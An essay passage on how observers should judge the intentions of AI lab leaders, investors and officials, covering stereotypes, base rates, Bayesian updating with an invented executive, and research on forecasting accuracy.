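AI Frontiers reasonably describes the problem as an insider threat. It proposes that the government eventually block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies. If 2% of utilitarians are dangerous, that would exclude 49 harmless people for every dangerous one, and it would miss anyone who hid their views. Ensuring that no single employee can release a powerful model would protect against utilitarians, accelerationists, spies and careless employees.

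### Labels that flatter

Bordalo and colleagues point out that many stereotypes are flattering, and people rarely ask for evidence for those. "Scientist" is one of the most flattering labels in AI. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and profiles often present this as a reason to trust him with AGI. The prize is excellent evidence of his ability and some evidence of what he enjoys working on. But earlier chemistry laureates include both Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear tests, and Fritz Haber, who directed Germany's first large poison-gas attack. Hassabis's own choices, such as his long negotiation for DeepMind's independence, are much better evidence of how he would use power.

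The label "safety-focused" needs the same scrutiny. Amodei's early safety research is good evidence that he thinks AI is dangerous, but not that he would let a competitor overtake him. Observers should be as cautious about judging him favorably for shared research interests as they are about judging him unfavorably for a shared house.

### Generals, Gulf investors and Chinese officials

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff fit the popular image of generals as eager for war when they pressed Kennedy to bomb Cuba during the missile crisis. But in 2002 Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver studied American conflicts from 1816 to 1992 and found that the United States started fewer of them when more of its political leaders were veterans, though it used more force once it had started. Someone forecasting how a retired general would handle military AI might therefore expect more reluctance to begin a conflict,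 which the label "hawkish" would miss, and less restraint afterwards.

The label "Gulf investors" groups together governments that were recently enemies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and state funds from both the UAE and Qatar have since invested in American AI labs. The chairman of MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that backed OpenAI, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. His office, much more than his nationality, is evidence that the fund will consider the state's interests as well as its returns. It isn't evidence that he wants to control OpenAI, and what he could do with the stake depends on its voting rights and contracts.

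Two studies count against the ways Westerners tend to see Chinese officials, either as obedient servants of the party or as far-sighted engineers promoted on merit. Victor Shih and colleagues found in 2012 that ties to senior leaders helped officials rise within the party's Central Committee, while strong economic growth in their provinces did not. Tianguang Meng and colleagues reported in 2017 that the provincial and city leaders they surveyed were willing to use citizens' suggestions, but less so when they sensed hostility between citizens and the state, a pattern that blind obedience would not produce. Neither study covers the few people at the top who would decide how China uses its most powerful AI, and nearly all the public evidence about those people comes from speeches and official acts.

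### When a label should count

Ignoring a group altogether is also a mistake, particularly when little is known about the individual. The best estimate of someone's conduct usually lies between their own record and the average for people like them:

estimate = w × individual's record + (1 − w) × group average

Here w is the reliability of the record. With the figures used earlier for single acts, it is 0.2 for one act and 0.71 for ten. Suppose that a group of executives scores −0.5 on average for accepting outside limits, where 0 is the average for all leaders, and that one of them has a record averaging +1. After one act, the estimate is

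0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2

and after ten it is about +0.57. The group should dominate the estimate for a newly appointed official, and count for little with Musk or Altman, whose acts fill thousands of pages.

The formula works only if the group average comes from data. The psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that his colleagues exaggerate how wrong people are about groups. In a 2015 review, he and his co-authors concluded that many beliefs about groups are quite accurate, with correlations between belief and reality often above 0.5. Bordalo and colleagues, who cite the review, agree that many studies find roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, but report stronger evidence of exaggeration for age and politics. They also quote another psychologist's summary of the field: "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate."

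A high correlation can also hide large errors. Across the eight groups in Ahler and Sood's survey, the average guesses correlate with the true shares at about 0.64. People were fairly good at ranking the groups by size, even though they wrongly believed more than a third of Republicans were rich. A 2005 study of 49 cultures by Antonio Terracciano and colleagues may be more relevant to beliefs about lab heads and Chinese officials. It found that beliefs about national character were almost unrelated to people's measured personalities.

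Acting on a base rate can also help make it true. If American officials assume that every Chinese lab serves the army and cut those labs off from foreign customers, the army will become more important to the labs.

### How leaders and spies read their rivals

Leaders tend to trust their personal impressions of people they have met, and such impressions might seem to correct for stereotypes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judged their adversaries' intentions. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 documents to study three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union in Reagan's second term.

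In theory, the leaders should have relied on costly signals, but they often disagreed about which acts were signals at all and gave great weight to what they had seen and heard in person, including an opponent's tone of voice and mood. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, kept believing that Hitler's aims were limited until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The invasion changed his mind partly because it broke promises Hitler had made to him personally. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince Reagan that Soviet intentions had changed.

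Prior beliefs mattered just as much. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, expected the worst of Germany and read its early moves as proof. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, expected the worst of the Soviet Union and continued to, even as Gorbachev made concessions that required real sacrifices. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, regarded the Soviets as opportunists and still did after they invaded Afghanistan.

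Intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from the weapons they were used to counting. British military chiefs estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. American estimates were sometimes circular because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from the predicted forces.

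Yarhi-Milo didn't test who was right, because that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended at the time. With hindsight, personal impressions seem to have misled Chamberlain and helped Reagan, and suspicion seems to have helped Vansittart more than Weinberger. Three cases can't establish which method is best, but they suggest why people who have met Altman or Amodei may be surer of their opinions than they should be. They also suggest why analysts who track data centres may see every new one as evidence of a plan to dominate, even though a lab that only wanted to keep up with its rivals would also buy chips.

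In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used software to classify over 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. For each week, they compared Soviet and East German statements and actions with White House documents that described the Soviets as resolved to get their way.

Soviet actions changed American beliefs the most. In one analysis, a hostile act had about eight times the effect of a private threat, though threats from senior officials had about half the effect of an act. Public statements had no detectable effect. They also varied more in hostility than private messages did, probably because Soviet leaders were addressing several audiences at once, so the private messages were clearer.

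Katagiri and Min's result seems to conflict with Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders often overlooked costly acts, but the two studies measured different things. Yarhi-Milo traced what particular leaders believed about an adversary's long-term aims, while Katagiri and Min counted documents about Soviet resolve in an immediate crisis, when acts such as sending tanks to a checkpoint are hard to overlook whatever a leader thinks of communism. Their result also depends on events and documents from the same week being connected, and it covers what convinced the White House, not whether the White House was correct. Journalists and voters judging AI leaders have a further disadvantage because they mostly see public statements, which were the least informative kind of signal in Berlin.

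### Character and situation

Even someone who focuses on actions can misread them by overlooking the pressure a person was under. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Students who knew that the writers had been assigned a side still tended to think that those who wrote pro-Castro essays favoured Castro. Psychologists later used the term "fundamental attribution error" for this tendency to explain actions by character and neglect circumstances.

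A 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson shows how much circumstances can affect behavior, even among people with a very flattering label. They had 40 students at a Princeton seminary walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a short talk. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The sample was small, but anyone who saw only the late group would probably have judged seminarians harshly.

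Observers who see a lab head shorten a safety test tend to conclude that he cares little about safety, even though lab heads in a race are almost always short of time. Bordalo and colleagues describe a related error about success. When a fund manager does well, people credit skill too much and luck too little, because skilled managers are over-represented among the winners, even if most winners were lucky. People will probably also think whoever wins the race to AGI is more brilliant, or more ruthless, than they are.

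A useful check is to imagine another leader doing the same thing. A reader who excuses a rushed release by Anthropic as a response to competition, but treats one by xAI as proof of recklessness, is relying on the label. If the two labs faced different pressures, the reader should be able to name them.

Circumstances can also become too easy an excuse, because leaders partly choose theirs, whereas the seminarians hadn't chosen to be late. A lab head who says that competition forced a hurried release may have founded the company that made the competition fiercer, raised money by promising speed, or turned down a merger that would have slowed things down. Those earlier decisions, made with more time and more alternatives, are better evidence of the person's values than the hurried release.

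## A worked estimate from mixed evidence

Evidence about a leader often conflicts, and an observer has to combine it into one estimate. This example uses an invented person, Joan, to make the arithmetic easier to follow and to avoid scoring a real person. Joan runs an AI company, and the question is whether she would obey an outside body's order to stop a profitable deployment.

### What would count as yes

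Suppose Joan's company has agreed in writing to obey a panel of independent inspectors. The panel orders it to withdraw a model that brings in at least a tenth of its revenue, and Joan thinks the order is mistaken. If she agreed with the order, we would learn little from her obedience about whether she accepts outside limits.

The answer is yes if the company cuts off every customer within seven days and keeps the model offline until the inspectors or a court lift the order. Joan may complain in public and appeal. The answer is no if she keeps selling the model during the appeal, sells it under another name or has the inspectors replaced. If a court suspends the order in the first week, the case counts as neither. Any fine must also be no larger than the profits at stake, because even a leader who cared nothing for outside limits would obey to avoid a larger one.

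### Choosing the base rate

No lab head has faced exactly this order, so the observer needs a comparison group that resembles Joan in relevant ways. A suitable group is heads of technology companies who were told to stop selling a profitable product by a body that couldn't quickly force them to. Companies under a legally binding recall order are a poor choice because they usually have to obey, and chief executives in general are too broad a group because most never receive such an order.

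Say the observer finds 20 such cases, and in six of them the company stopped within a week. That gives a base rate of 30%. Counting cases is safer than relying on an impression, because people exaggerate how common a group's most distinctive traits are. But 20 cases is a small sample, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

so the true rate could easily be 20% or 40%. It could also be higher than the count suggests, because a company that fights an order makes news and one that quietly obeys may not.

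### The calculation

The observer has three pieces of evidence about Joan. She promised in public to obey the inspectors. She turned down an investor who offered $2 billion if she ended the agreement with the inspectors. And she told a colleague in a private message that she would hate to let outsiders switch off a model that worked.

For each one, the observer estimates what percentage of leaders would have done the same, first among those who would obey the order and then among those who wouldn't. All the percentages are invented.

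| Evidence | Leaders who would obey | Leaders who wouldn't | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | – | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Public promise | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Refusal of $2 billion | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2.06 | 67% |
| Private message | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 1.03 | 51% |

In one line, using Bayes' rule:

0.43 × 1.2 × 4 × 0.5 ≈ 1.03  
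probability = 1.03 / 2.03 ≈ 51%

The message only halves the odds because people who would obey an order also grumble about it in private.

Now suppose that newspapers praised Joan's refusal and engineers queued up to work for her, and that she could have expected both. Some leaders who would never obey the inspectors might then have refused the money too, for the publicity. If 20% of them would have done so instead of 10%, the ratio for the refusal falls to 2:

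0.43 × 1.2 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.51  
probability = 0.51 / 1.51 ≈ 34%

The refusal and the message now cancel out, leaving Joan where the promise alone had put her.

People find this kind of correction difficult. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg et al., 2020) calls it "explaining away" and gives the example of a wet lawn. If either rain or a sprinkler could have wet the grass, learning that it rained removes the reason to suspect the sprinkler. Joan's hope of good publicity explains away only part of her refusal, because $2 billion is a lot to pay for publicity.

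### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. When two pieces are linked, the second ratio has to compare people who have already produced the first:

ratio for both = ratio for the refusal × ratio for the promise among leaders who refused

If Joan made her promise in the press release announcing the refusal, the promise adds almost no evidence, since nearly every leader who turned down such an offer would say something similar. Its ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1, which lowers the original 51% to 46%.

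That error is small because the promise was weak evidence. Counting strong evidence twice causes a larger error. An observer who reads about the refusal in a newspaper, then hears about it from an employee who read the same article, might multiply the odds by 4 twice and arrive at 80%. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes experiments in which many people made this mistake, and their beliefs swung too far as a result.

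The opposite mistake is to treat independent evidence as if it added nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people fail to see how strong two weak signs of a rare event are when combined. Suppose that one leader in 100 plans to disable a company's outside checks, and that two unconnected warning signs are each ten times as common among such leaders as among others. One sign raises the probability to 9%, and both raise it to 50%. Someone who averaged the two estimates would stay at 9%.

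### How the evidence reached the observer

The ratio of 0.5 for Joan's message assumes that outsiders saw a small, random sample of what she wrote. If a rival's lawyers had searched ten years of her messages for the most damaging one, they would probably have found something like it whatever her values were. Perhaps such a search would find a similar message from 90% of leaders who would obey and 95% of those who wouldn't. The ratio is then about 0.95, and the estimate that uses a ratio of 4 for the refusal rises from 51% to 66%.

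The refusal needs the same check, because companies announce the offers they turn down and keep quiet about the ones they accept. If Joan had already weakened the inspectors' powers in two earlier deals that nobody reported, the refusal would be a misleading sample of her conduct. The observer should ask whether an acceptance would also have become public. If not, the one known refusal is weaker evidence than it seems.

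### Reporting a range

Nobody knows nearly enough about Joan to justify an answer as precise as 34.0%. One way to find an honest range is to start from 34% and change one input at a time to the lowest and highest values that seem reasonable.

| Input | Value used | Reasonable range | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 20% to 40% | 23% to 44% |
| Promise | 1.2 | 1 to 1.5 | 30% to 39% |
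| Refusal | 2 | 1.5 to 4 | 28% to 51% |
| Message | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.95 | 29% to 49% |

Setting all four inputs to their lowest values gives 13%, and setting them all to their highest gives 79%. But the observer is unlikely to have erred in the same direction on all four. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square the change each one makes to the logarithm of the odds, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about 21% to 60%.

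The observer could therefore report "about one in three, and probably between 20% and 60%". The range is wide, but a legislator deciding whether the inspectors need legal powers would probably want them at either end of it. In the table, the base rate, the refusal and the message each move the estimate by 20 points or more. More speeches from Joan would hardly change it, so it would be more useful to find more past cases, learn how common such refusals are and ask how the message came to light.

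Replacing the numbers with words would lose information. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this case and tests the general point on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the forecasts into the categories that intelligence agencies use, such as "likely" and "very likely", consistently made them less accurate. Readers also disagree about what such words mean. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" can span 43 percentage points.

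### Does a structured method help?

Structured methods have a good record where there are many past cases. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that fixed rules predicted about 10% more accurately on average than experts who weighed the evidence in their heads. But people usually build these rules from data on how earlier cases turned out, and nobody has that data for lab heads.

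Intelligence agencies face a similar shortage and often teach *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The analyst then picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, without counting evidence in favour. In Joan's case, the refusal counts against "she wouldn't obey" and the message counts against "she would". If the analyst marks both simply as inconsistent, the result is a tie. The table doesn't include the base rate, and Dhami et al. (2019) note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

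Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have had mixed but mostly disappointing results. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel had 227 Canadian graduates judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. Those using ACH were no more consistent than those using no technique. The experiment couldn't test accuracy, because the evidence was deliberately vague and the cases had no correct answer.

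Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, in which those using ACH were marginally less accurate than those left to their own methods. The ACH users were much better at telling which clues were informative, but this didn't improve their probability estimates. In another experiment, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, say the common view that such techniques are imperfect but better than nothing is probably wrong.

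The method used for Joan may be no better than ACH. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a technique that breaks Bayes' rule into steps, much like the calculation above. Neither made people more accurate or helped them handle overlapping evidence. An observer who works through the arithmetic alone therefore shouldn't expect it to correct bad inputs, though it makes them visible.

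Working in a group seems to help more. In Korb and colleagues' experiment, teams of six to nine people drew causal diagrams, entered the probabilities into software and discussed them anonymously. They did far better than individuals on problems involving overlapping evidence and explaining away. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of the software and the teamwork, and the problems supplied exact probabilities, which observers of AI leaders have to guess.

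### Averaging and updating

The simplest improvement is to average several people's estimates. If three people separately estimate Joan's chance of obeying at 20%, 34% and 60%, the average is 38%. They should write down their numbers before they talk, and they should not all rely on the same profile of her, because averaging can't remove an error they share.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that averaging people's probabilities and adjusting each person's probabilities to obey the laws of probability both produced large gains in accuracy. For the 50 British analysts, doing both removed 61% of the error, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle, but averaging improved the ranking of the possibilities only with the real analysts' answers.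 Atanasov (2023) reports that the skill of the forecasters may matter more than the method of combining their estimates.

Much of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections and nuclear tests. The winning team, which included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, found that forecasts became more accurate when people were trained in probability, when they worked in teams, and when the best forecasters were grouped together. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, describes the experiments. The training took about an hour, included how to choose a comparison group and calculate a base rate, and made forecasts 8–10% more accurate.

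*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), a study of 515 participants, found that the best forecasters also changed their estimates often but by small amounts. Telling people to make smaller changes wouldn't help, and shrinking everyone's changes by computer made the forecasts worse. Good forecasters needed only small changes because their first estimates were already good. In Joan's case, an observer who considered publicity immediately would have gone from 34% to 51% on hearing of the refusal. One who forgot about it would have gone to 67% and later had to lower the estimate.

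The tournament differed from Joan's case in two ways. News about its questions mostly came in small pieces, whereas evidence about a leader's values may come in a few large ones, such as a court releasing her messages. Half the tournament's questions also closed within about 81 days, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right, but observers may never learn whether they were right about Joan, because she may never receive the order. They can get some practice by also forecasting questions that will be settled soon, such as whether she will publish the inspectors' next report on time.

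### Do the numbers dress up prejudice?

One objection is that the observer made up every ratio. An intelligence textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues says that an analyst who chooses between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance is "back to relying on gut feeling". Someone who disliked Joan could give the refusal a ratio of 1.5 and the message 0.3, and arrive at 19%. An admirer could choose 5 and 0.9 and arrive at 70%, which would look just as scientific.

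This is true, but the same two people would disagree just as much if one called her "ruthless" and the other called her "principled". Writing down the ratios shows them that they disagree mainly about how many leaders would turn down $2 billion for good publicity and about how the lawyers found the message, and they can look for evidence on both. Anyone can also check whether the critic would use the same ratios for the head of a company the critic likes. This test is fairer if the critic writes down the ratios before learning who the leader is.

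Written reasons also help others judge the forecaster. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the reasoning behind more than 55,000 tournament forecasts. The scores predicted accuracy, though they were better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Human raters judged accuracy less well, and they favoured long explanations even though length had almost nothing to do with accuracy.

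Checking each ratio won't reveal evidence that the observer left out. If Joan's critic had never mentioned the refusal, every remaining number could be fair and the estimate would still be only 20%. Her critics and admirers should therefore both add to the list of evidence before anyone multiplies the ratios.
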